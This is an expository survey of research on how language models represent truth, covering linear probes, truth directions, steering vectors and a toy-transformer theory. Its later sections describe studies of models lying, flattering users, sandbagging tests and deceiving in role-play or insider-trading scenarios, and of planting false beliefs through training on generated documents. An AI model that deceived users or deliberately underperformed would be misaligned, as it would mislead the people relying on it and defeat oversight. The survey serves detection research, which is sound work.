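In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued that keeping track of truth helps a language model predict text. The sentence after "The sun orbits the Earth" may well call this a past misconception, while the sentence after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be about the other planets. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer that learned to separate true from false statements for a similar reason.

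A model can write something that it represents as false, because it generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. Pluto was once classified as the smallest planet, so "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible way to start a sentence. GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took true statements from tables and made false ones, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", by inserting a value from another row. They trained a non-linear classifier with three hidden layers on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth.

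The classifier's average accuracy at the best of five layers was 71 percent for OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, and 83 percent for LLaMA-2-7B. The LLaMA results ranged from 69 percent on statements about elements to 92 percent on statements about cities. Prompting OPT directly with a few labelled examples gave only 54 percent. The classifier reached 86.4 percent on its own training data with the real labels but 62.5 percent with randomly shuffled ones, so it was not just memorizing.

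The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. Its accuracy was between 56 and 64 percent, depending on the layer, and it called about 70 percent of the sentences true. Using some of these sentences to choose a stricter threshold raised accuracy on the rest to 71 percent at best. Some of the errors may come from the labels. Three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter.

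### The word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Their classifiers, trained on other topics, were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts. When they negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent.

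These scores are worse than guessing. To score well below 50 percent, a classifier has to follow something that tends to stay the same when someone inserts "not", even though this reverses the statement's truth. One example is whether the sentence mentions things that belong together. A classifier that had learned to detect "true and contains no negation" would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time.

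More varied training data helped only a little. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53 and 60 percent.

They also doubt that better data can fully solve the problem. Researchers can train and test a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, but they want to use it on statements they can't, such as "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase". A probe for "accepted by the scientific community" would do as well as a probe for truth on nearly every test anyone could set.

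### Cities, translations and numbers

For *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark built datasets to separate truth from some of the properties that could be mistaken for it. Each dataset uses one sentence template, and the statements are simple enough that a large model can very likely label them correctly. They cover the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other datasets contain negations of these statements, or pairs of them joined with "and" or "or".

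The way the statements are constructed rules out several shortcuts. False statements about cities name each country as often as true ones do, so a probe can't succeed by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. In the "and" statements, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2 (about 71 percent), so the whole statement is true half the time.

Negation also helps distinguish truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. The table shows the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that the model assigns to it.

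| Dataset | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in France. | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | 0.95 |
| Negated Spanish words | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | −0.89 |

As a further control, Marks and Tegmark had a model write 10,000 passages of ordinary text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on these passages learns to recognize probable text without being trained on any factual statements.

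To find out where a model might store truth, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled statements, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the model again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from the second run into the first, one layer and token position at a time. Copying affected the answer in three places: the name of the city, the end of the statement (including its final period), and the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They took their activations from the period, at layer 15, because an activation there can summarize the whole statement before the model starts on its answer. In the 70B model, the effect at the end of the statement appeared for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words.

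### The difference in means as a probe

The simplest probe that Marks and Tegmark tested uses θ, the difference-in-means vector for true and false statements. With the data centered on its average, an activation x counts as true if θ · x is positive. When training and test statements come from the same dataset, they use a corrected version:

θ · Σ⁻¹x.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group, which records how they vary for reasons other than truth.

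In the toy model of film and hotel reviews, the difference-in-means vector for praise was (3, 4), and the topic moved the first number up or down by 1 within each group. Suppose random noise adds 0.01 to the variance of each number, so that the variances within each group are 1.01 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The correction, applying Σ⁻¹, divides 3 by 1.01 and 4 by 0.01, which gives about (3, 400). This vector points almost exactly along (0, 1), the probe whose output doesn't depend on the topic.

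Logistic regression makes a similar correction automatically. Marks and Tegmark prove that it finds the same direction as the corrected difference in means if both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance. They consider this correction a drawback for anyone who wants to know how the model represents truth, because it tilts the fitted weights away from any other feature whose direction overlaps with the truth direction. The plain difference in means keeps the direction in which the activations move, but is somewhat less accurate.

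A theorem about concept erasure gives another reason to prefer θ. If the average activation is the same for true and false statements, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess on the usual training losses. Removing θ from the activations makes the averages equal, and removing any other single direction does not.

In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than" together) correctly classified more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish words, whichever method Marks and Tegmark used to fit them. The two kinds of statements share almost no words and require different knowledge, so this is good evidence for a shared direction. Centering each dataset separately made the test somewhat easier, though, because the boundary between true and false didn't have to carry over from one topic to the other.

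The probes trained on probable and improbable text did well on the affirmative statements about Spanish words, but worse than chance on datasets in which probable statements tend to be false. The truth probes were therefore not just detecting probability. But every statement was uncontroversial, so Marks and Tegmark could not rule out that the probes were detecting whether a statement is commonly believed or easy to verify, rather than whether it is true.

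Larger models also represented the truth of different kinds of statements more similarly. In LLaMA-2-7B, number comparisons clustered by features such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13B model separated true from false comparisons, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, the two directions were aligned.

### Two directions and four statements

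Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with a second direction. They approximate an activation as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the average for the dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P is a polarity-sensitive one. Among affirmative statements it points towards the true ones, but among negated statements it points towards the false ones.

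For example, let t_G be (2, 0) and t_P be (0, 3), and subtract the averages so that μ drops out.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Probe (2, 3) | Probe (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (2, 3) | 13 | 4 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | (−2, −3) | −13 | −4 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | (2, −3) | −5 | 4 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−2, 3) | 5 | −4 |

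With only the first two statements, the difference in means is (4, 6), or (2, 3) after halving. A probe along this direction classifies those two correctly but gets both negated statements wrong. With all four statements, the difference in means is (4, 0), which points along t_G, and a probe along it classifies all four correctly.

If the two vectors are perpendicular, the probe from affirmative statements gives a negated statement the score

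τ (|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

So it reverses the answers if t_P is longer than t_G, as in the table. It gives no information if they are equally long, and it works if t_G is longer.

The product τp is 1 for "Paris is in France" and for "Paris is not in France", and −1 for the two statements about Japan. In this example, t_P therefore reflects whether the city is in the country, whether or not the statement contains "not". Marks and Tegmark had suspected that such a feature existed and called it "close association".

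Truth is then the product of association and polarity, just as the color of an Othello disc is the product of "mine or yours" and whose turn it is. For the same reason, no linear probe could calculate truth from association and polarity alone. If one linear probe works for both affirmative and negated statements, the model must already have combined those features.

Bürger and colleagues tested their account on six topics at layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They averaged the activations for true and for false statements in each dataset and looked for the main directions of variation. Affirmative statements alone had one dominant direction. Adding negated statements produced a second, and adding statements with "and" and "or" did not produce a third. The first direction had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with t_G, and the second had one of 0.93 with t_P. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B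 and LLaMA-2-13B.

The two directions didn't capture everything related to truth. After the researchers erased both, a newly trained probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements no longer worked on other topics. Each topic seems to have some features of its own that correlate with truth. When the researchers added statements joined by "and" to the training data after the erasure, the new probe also worked on statements joined by "or", so some shared structure remained, but it made little difference to accuracy.

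Their classifier combines t_G with a separate direction for polarity, which adjusts the threshold. Its accuracy averaged 94 percent on topics it had not seen, about the same as logistic regression. On statements with "and" and "or", which were also new to it, it reached 75 percent, a modest result for a direction described as universal in the paper's title. Logistic regression reached 70 percent on the same statements.

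The classifier did better on short role-plays in which the model had a reason to lie, such as selling a house with termites. It distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression. Slides for a later presentation of *Truth is Universal* give 93.8 percent for the role-plays.

### Other layers, harder tasks and different prompts

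Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that layer 12 lies in the middle of a transition.

A probe trained on affirmative statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, meaning that it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers it began to work on negated statements too. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation each of the two directions explained:

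| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction | General truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% |
| Middle layers | falling | the larger of the two |

The formula for the four statements predicts this pattern. A vector's share of the variation grows with the square of its length, so t_P is the longer vector at layer 7, and the probe should reverse its answers on negated statements there. The scores should cancel out at layer 12, and the probe should work in later layers.

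The two-direction account also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the directions from false to true for cities and negated cities were opposite. They then became perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. In the two-direction account, the direction is t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones, so their dot product is again |t_G|² − |t_P|², which is negative when t_P is longer and positive when t_G is longer.

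The two-direction account therefore still describes how models represent simple facts, provided that the lengths of the vectors can change from layer to layer. But Poulis and colleagues are right that models do not always represent truth with two equally important dimensions. These seem to appear at a stage when the model has linked Paris with France but has only partly processed the "not".

#### Sums and counting

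Poulis and colleagues then tested statements that the model can't check by recalling a fact. Some are equations with one to three operations, from "37 + 15 = 52" to "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". Others require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

For these statements, truth became readable at much later layers than it did for simple facts. At layer 12, a probe for equations with one operation had an AUROC of only about 0.65. Statements that involved counting over two cities were an exception and behaved like simple recall, probably because the model can check each city separately without keeping a count.

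A probe trained on one-operation equations at layer 25 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and joined statements about cities, which supports a truth direction shared between arithmetic and geography. Probes transferred less well to harder tasks. A probe trained on two-city counting scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on those longer lists scored 0.82. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

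The failure on counting is more informative than the failure on long equations. The 0.82 shows that the activations contain linear information about whether the count is right, but not along the direction that works for shorter lists. On long equations, the probes may have failed simply because the model hadn't worked out the answer. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so their results don't show whether the model lacked a truth direction or hadn't done the calculation. The harder statements were also longer.

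#### Asking for a judgment

The truth direction can also depend on the prompt. In most of this research, the model is given a statement without being asked whether it is true. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, probes trained with the question were nearly perpendicular to those trained without it, while probes for different wordings of the question were similar to each other. Results were consistent when both prompts ended in a period, so the difference wasn't due to the final token.

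Probe weights also depend on what else varies in the activations, so nearly perpendicular weights don't prove that the model represents truth in two separate ways. Applying the old probes to the new prompts tests this more directly. The old probes' scores dropped sharply at some layers for simple and negated facts, and were consistently much lower for counting.

In other respects, asking the model for a judgment made its representation of truth more uniform. A probe trained on two-operation equations transferred poorly to facts about cities when the model was only reading the statements, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 when the model was asked to judge them. A model that has to answer "yes" or "no" may put different kinds of correctness into a common format, which is less useful when it is only reading. If so, the direction may reflect the coming answer as much as truth.

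#### How many dimensions

Research on a model's own answers also bears on how many directions truth needs. Bhandari and colleagues trained non-linear probes on trivia questions, using only the directions along which Gemma-2-2b's activations varied most. With 64 directions, the probe kept 85 percent of its margin above chance on new trivia questions, but only 56 percent on PopQA, a dataset about more obscure people and things. With 16 directions, it kept 72 percent on the trivia questions and was no better than chance on PopQA.

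These numbers suggest that information about obscure subjects lies in less prominent parts of the activation. They don't measure how many dimensions truth has, since a single truth direction could be spread across many directions of high variation. The more flexible probe also doesn't always transfer best. In Qwen2.5-3B, one of the three models, the plain difference in means had the best score on PopQA (0.67, against 0.57 for the non-linear probe), although it was close to chance on the trivia questions used to choose its layer.

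*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticizes the methods behind most truth probes and proposes a probe with more than two classes. A two-label probe has to place every statement somewhere between true and false, even statements the model has no information about.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

A probe can separate true statements from false ones by their activations even if the model never uses the difference. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that a later layer can map two well-separated groups of activations to the same output.

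Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant to make a model answer questions more truthfully by using a truth direction. It uses linear probes for truthfulness and shifts the activations by a difference-in-means vector while the model runs. Marks and Tegmark note that Li and colleagues worked with intentionally misleading questions and did not test the shift on inputs that differed from the training data.

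In such a test, Marks and Tegmark took a direction vector from statements about cities or numbers and applied it to statements about Spanish words. The prompt contained two labelled examples and a third statement, which the model had to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added the vector to the activations at the end of the statement if it was false and subtracted it if it was true, using the layers that had mattered in the copying experiment.

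Their measure of success compares the change with the normal gap between true and false statements. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For the edit that should make false statements look true, the effect is

(D for edited false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

Suppose D averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the edit raises the average for false ones to 0.42. The effect is the rise divided by the original gap, 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means the edit did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it raised the average for false statements to the usual average for true ones. The table gives the effects on false statements.

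| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

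A vector from sentences about cities can thus make a model accept most false translations. In the 13B model, the difference-in-means vector had a much larger effect than the logistic regression vector, although the probes were about equally accurate on these statements. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector to move its own probe's reading by the same amount, from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. The gap therefore shows that a change in a probe's reading may have little effect on the model. It also fits Yao and colleagues' argument that probe weights and offsets are different kinds of object.

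Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish words, but in the 13B model it reduced the effect of the difference-in-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

The last row of the table fits least well with the claim that the model uses a truth direction. In the 13B model, a vector from text with no factual statements had an effect of 0.70, almost as large as that of the vector from cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because true translations are nearly always the more probable ones, with a correlation of 0.95. Making a false translation look like probable text could then be enough to make the model answer "TRUE".

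Edits meant to make true statements look false separate the two explanations better than edits in the other direction. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the vector from statements about cities and their negations had effects of 0.97 in the 13B model and 0.95 in the 70B model, while the vector from probable text had effects of only 0.54 and 0.27. Negated statements about translations would be a better test, because the truth vector and the probability vector should push the answer in opposite directions.

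The prompts asked the model to label statements as true or false, so the edits show that it uses these activations for that task. Even a clear success there wouldn't show that it uses the same direction when it writes an essay or answers a question.

### When steering fails

A vector that works on average can still fail on individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports earlier findings that steering has little effect on some inputs, has the opposite of the intended effect on others, and barely changes some behaviors. Strong steering can make the text worse, and a vector may stop working when the prompt changes. Braun lists inference-time intervention among the methods that had worked in constrained settings such as multiple-choice tests.

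Braun looked for the causes of unreliable steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets about an assistant's behavior and personality. Each steering vector was the average of the differences between paired examples. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the vector.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tests this idea on six newer models and 38 datasets, five of them about truthfulness. It defines steerability as how fast the model's preference for the desired answer rises as the vector gets longer. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

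|μ|² / (total variance in one group + total variance in the other),

where μ is the difference in means. In the toy model of reviews, |μ|² is 25 and each group has a variance of 1, so the ratio is 12.5. Across the real datasets and layers, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which accounts for a little over half of the variation.

There are two explanations for why poorly separated concepts are hard to steer. The training examples may fail to reveal the concept's direction, or the concept may not have a single direction. *Signatures of Steerability* supports the first explanation with artificial activations that contain a known feature direction. The ratio was high when the difference in means was close to that direction, and it depended much less on how many other features were active. But the simulation assumes that a direction exists, so it can't show that real concepts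 have one. Braun favors the second explanation, that many behaviors have non-linear representations that a fixed vector only approximates.

Braun also made steering vectors for the same behaviors from seven types of prompts. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, yet they worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Similarly, the truth probes that Poulis and colleagues found with and without an instruction to judge correctness were nearly perpendicular to each other. A vector that reliably changes a behavior may be only one of several that would do so.

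## A one-layer transformer: why a truth direction would form

During pretraining, a language model learns only to predict the next token, and nobody labels its training text as true or false, yet linear probes can later separate true statements from false ones. The separation comes from training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals, and all four reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the model had random weights.

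General theories such as that of Jiang and colleagues explain why a model might represent a concept as a direction if the concept affects the next token. They don't explain why truth would affect the next token, since a model has to predict the falsehoods in its training text as well as the truths.

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that tracking truth helps with prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore give "flat" a higher probability.

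The idea builds on *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that models group truthful sources by features they share, such as a formal style. The researchers trained the chatbot Alpaca on truthful answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Alpaca then answered 74 percent of unrelated questions from the same dataset truthfully, up from 39 percent, while training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement. On a second dataset, the share rose only from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error. Part of the gain on the first dataset may come from Alpaca learning to say "no", which is often the right answer there. Ravfogel and colleagues' version of the idea doesn't need true statements to have a recognizable style.

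### Do false statements appear together?

To check the hypothesis on real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 documents annotated for whether each event happened. Of about 71,000 events with a definite label, 2.09 percent were "certainly false". If these false events were spread at random, both events in a pair from the same document would be false 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.090 percent, about twice as high.

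With this many events, the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. If one event in a document is certainly false, the probability that another is false rises from about 2 percent to about 4 percent.

Another problem is that the label "certainly false" marks an event that the text denies, rather than a false statement. The labels come from *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators judged each event from the text alone. In "The rebels did not attack the city", the attack would be certainly false even if the sentence is true. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) took them from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, about a third of them on military conflicts. The count therefore shows that denials cluster in encyclopedia articles. This is weak evidence that false statements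 cluster too, though that is plausible.

### A toy world of paired facts

The main argument uses an artificial language in which the hypothesis is true by design. Every text consists of two subject-attribute pairs, such as "France Paris Egypt Cairo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the list of A attributes.

Suppose a model has memorized all the facts and has to predict the last word. If it ignores the first pair, its best option is to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and each of the others (1 − ρ)/A. Its average loss, in bits, is then about

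−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂[(1 − ρ)/A].

If the model uses the first pair to find out which kind of text it is reading, it loses nothing on correct texts and log₂ A bits on random ones, or (1 − ρ) log₂ A on average. The difference between the two losses is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is the binary entropy of ρ. This is the most that tracking truth can save, and the saving approaches it as the list of attributes gets longer. It is 1 bit when half the texts are correct, 0.72 bits at 80 percent and 0.08 bits at 99 percent. So the incentive is weak when nearly all text is correct, but it doesn't vanish.

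### How a difference in length becomes a direction

The simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues analyzed has one attention layer. At each position, the layer applies a learned matrix to the vectors of all the tokens so far, averages the results and adds the average to the current token's vector. A normalization step then divides the vector by its length. Each word has one coordinate that marks it as an input and another that holds its score as the next word. Each position in the text also has its own coordinate.

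After training, the matrix had a regular pattern. A subject raises the score of its correct attribute and subtracts its own input coordinate. An attribute does the opposite, lowering its own score and adding the input coordinate of the subject it belongs to. If all the coefficients are 1, the contributions are:

| | France Paris | France Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| From "France" | − France, + score of Paris | − France, + score of Paris |
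| From the attribute | + France, − score of Paris | + Japan, − score of Tokyo |
| Sum | 0 | − France, + Japan, + score of Paris, − score of Tokyo |

For the true pair, everything cancels. What remains is the current token's own vector, which has a 1 for the word "Paris" and a 1 for the second position, so its squared length is 2. For the false pair, four terms survive. Averaging over two tokens halves each of them, and the squared length is 2 + 4 × (1/2)² = 3. (The layer's contributions from the position coordinates cancel in both cases.)

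Before normalization, no linear probe at the attribute's position can use this difference. Each vector is the sum of a part that depends only on the subject and a part that depends only on the attribute. The vectors for "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" therefore add up to the same total as those for "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". As with black and white discs in Othello-GPT, no linear probe can put both true pairs on one side of its threshold and both false pairs on the other.

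Normalization makes the true and false pairs linearly separable. The coordinate for the second position is 1 in every pair, but dividing each vector by its length turns it into 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones. A probe that reads only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.64, classifies every pair correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for any positive coefficients, a linear separator exists with normalization but not without it.

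The cancellation also affects the next prediction. Suppose the third word is "Egypt". Leaving aside the position terms, the normalized score of "Cairo" after "France Paris" is 0.27, and all other attributes score 0. After "France Tokyo", nothing has canceled the score of "Paris", so "Cairo" and "Paris" tie at 0.24. The model thus gives the memorized answer a clear lead only after a true pair, which is appropriate if the last word is probably random after a false one.

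In a simplified version without position coordinates, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large steps of gradient descent are enough to produce this pattern. The pattern appears even if the training data contains no false pairs. But the proof assumes that the model always attends equally to all earlier tokens. When they let the model learn where to attend and trained it only on true pairs, it soon stopped attending to the first pair and developed no truth direction.

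### First the facts, then the direction

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all parts of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99 percent of the texts correct. Training had two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorized the facts and gave the correct final attribute a probability close to 1, even after a false pair. A linear probe could detect truth only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorized answer a lower probability after a false pair.

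As in the simpler model, the probes worked only on activations after normalization. When 99.9 percent of the texts were correct, the truth direction still formed but took longer. Models with three layers usually used a different method. At the first attribute, they computed whether the first pair was true, then copied the result to the second subject.

The same two phases appeared in small transformers with two to nine layers trained on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts with false variants. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on the artificial language or on leaving out the MLPs. But the researchers always paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary text has enough of this co-occurrence to produce the effect.

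### Traces in pretrained models

In a model trained on ordinary text, false statements should make the correct answer to the next question less likely. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3-8B with sentences about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. At layer 11, adding three times the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences tended to raise that probability again.

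Both results fit the hypothesis, but the first would also occur if the model were continuing the pattern of wrong answers in its prompt. The steering test covered only one relation, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that steering along a more general truth direction slightly reduced performance.

The training history of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public intermediate versions, can be compared more closely with the toy model. Each prompt contained several statements, with either true or false ones before the last, and the probe had to distinguish these two kinds of context. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model was about the next token, measured by entropy, after false statements than after true ones.

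| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The uncertainty kept growing after memorization had slowed, which resembles the second phase. But no sudden transition occurred, and the probe's accuracy was already well above chance when the model could complete fewer than half of the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because a real model keeps encountering new facts.

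They also found no sign that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the truth signal built up gradually over many layers. The toy model shows that a truth direction can form without labels, but large models probably don't form theirs by the same canceling and rescaling. The more general idea, that truth becomes readable because it helps predict later text, could still be correct.

### Frequent statements and true ones

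In the toy world, the "correct" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often. If "France Rome" had been the usual pair in training, the layer would have memorized it, and "France Paris" would have produced the longer vector. The account therefore explains how a model could separate statements that agree with most of its training text from statements that don't, but not how it could separate true statements from widely shared errors.

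The false attributes in the toy world are also random, so each falsehood is rare. Real misconceptions are more consistent. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared random and consistent errors by training transformers on mathematics problems that appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For each problem, Krestnikov calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability of the correct solution and every possible wrong one. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent.

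When the errors were random, the share was 59 percent in a model with 86 million parameters. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the share was 49 percent, and models with up to 3 billion parameters also showed no clear preference for the truth. The models did slightly prefer the correct solution when the false rule had a different design and affected only the first multiplication. When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the models preferred the false solution, in 72 percent of comparisons when it made up 60 percent of the data and in 90 percent when it made up 80 percent.

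These results concern the models' output probabilities, and Krestnikov did not look for directions. But the results make it doubtful that next-token prediction by itself favors truth over a consistent falsehood. They also matter for the theory's assumption that a model memorizes the correct facts first, because that assumption is safe only if correct facts are more frequent than false claims.

What a model treats as true may not be stable during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave intermediate versions of the open model OLMo 3 a list of obviously true and obviously false claims, followed by a surprising but true one, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that judges by plausibility alone will label the list correctly but get the last claim wrong. Performance on such claims and on common misconceptions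 rose and fell abruptly between versions, unlike the toy model's single, lasting transition, while performance on standard tests was stable. These results don't contradict the frequency account, however, because a surprising fact can sound false even when most texts on the subject state it.

The most direct evidence that probes follow the training text comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. For each of several falsehoods, they separately trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated it as fact. One falsehood was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then applied truth probes trained on general knowledge questions. For most of the falsehoods, the probes classified the new claim as true and the original fact as false. The main exceptions were falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows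 an inverse cube law.

The probes may have been working properly here, since the model also defended most of these claims in arguments. If so, they measured what the model believes, which is what someone needs to catch a lying model, but they could not reveal errors the model had learned from its data. However, a convincing system prompt changed the probes' readings in much the same way, even though the model often gave up the prompt's claims when challenged. So the probes may also respond to what the current context presents as true.

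Some trace of the original facts may survive. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues trained new probes on a mixture of genuine facts, implanted facts and implanted falsehoods. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, including ones about topics that were not in their training data, but failed on the most plausible claims, such as invented news from after the model's original training. Where the probes succeeded, they may have relied on something other than the model's disbelief, because the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

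## Lying, flattery and role-play: where truth probes fail

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition, under which a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. (Everyday usage also requires an intent to deceive.) A model that has learned from generated documents that cakes bake best at 450°F will give bad advice, but it isn't lying, because it believes the advice. A truth probe can at best show that the model represents a statement as false, which isn't enough to establish a lie because the model may not be asserting the statement.

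| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the model represent it as false? | Is the model lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats a misconception from its training text | Yes | No | No |
| It reads a user's claim that Oslo is the capital of England | Yes | Yes | No |
| It flatters a user by endorsing an answer it represents as wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It plays a flat-earther | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the definition |

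To test a lie detector, researchers need to know what the model believes, which is difficult for the same reasons that motivate Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief. They usually ask the same question in a neutral setting and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) samples five answers from the default assistant and counts anything that later contradicts them as a lie, even if the model is playing a conspiracy theorist. The paper argues that users read the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model may sincerely adopt the false belief during a role-play, in which case it wouldn't be lying by their definition.

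### From short facts to strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe on short scientific facts and tested it on more elaborate deception. They placed each fact after an instruction to be honest and, separately, after one to be dishonest. The probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the words of the fact, excluding its ending. Because those words were the same in both versions, the probe could distinguish them only by how the instruction changed the activations.

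The researchers scored each reply by averaging the probe's readings over its tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1 percent of ordinary replies to harmless instructions. The test scenarios included role-plays in which a character has a reason to deceive someone, a case of insider trading, and sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The probe reportedly caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies.

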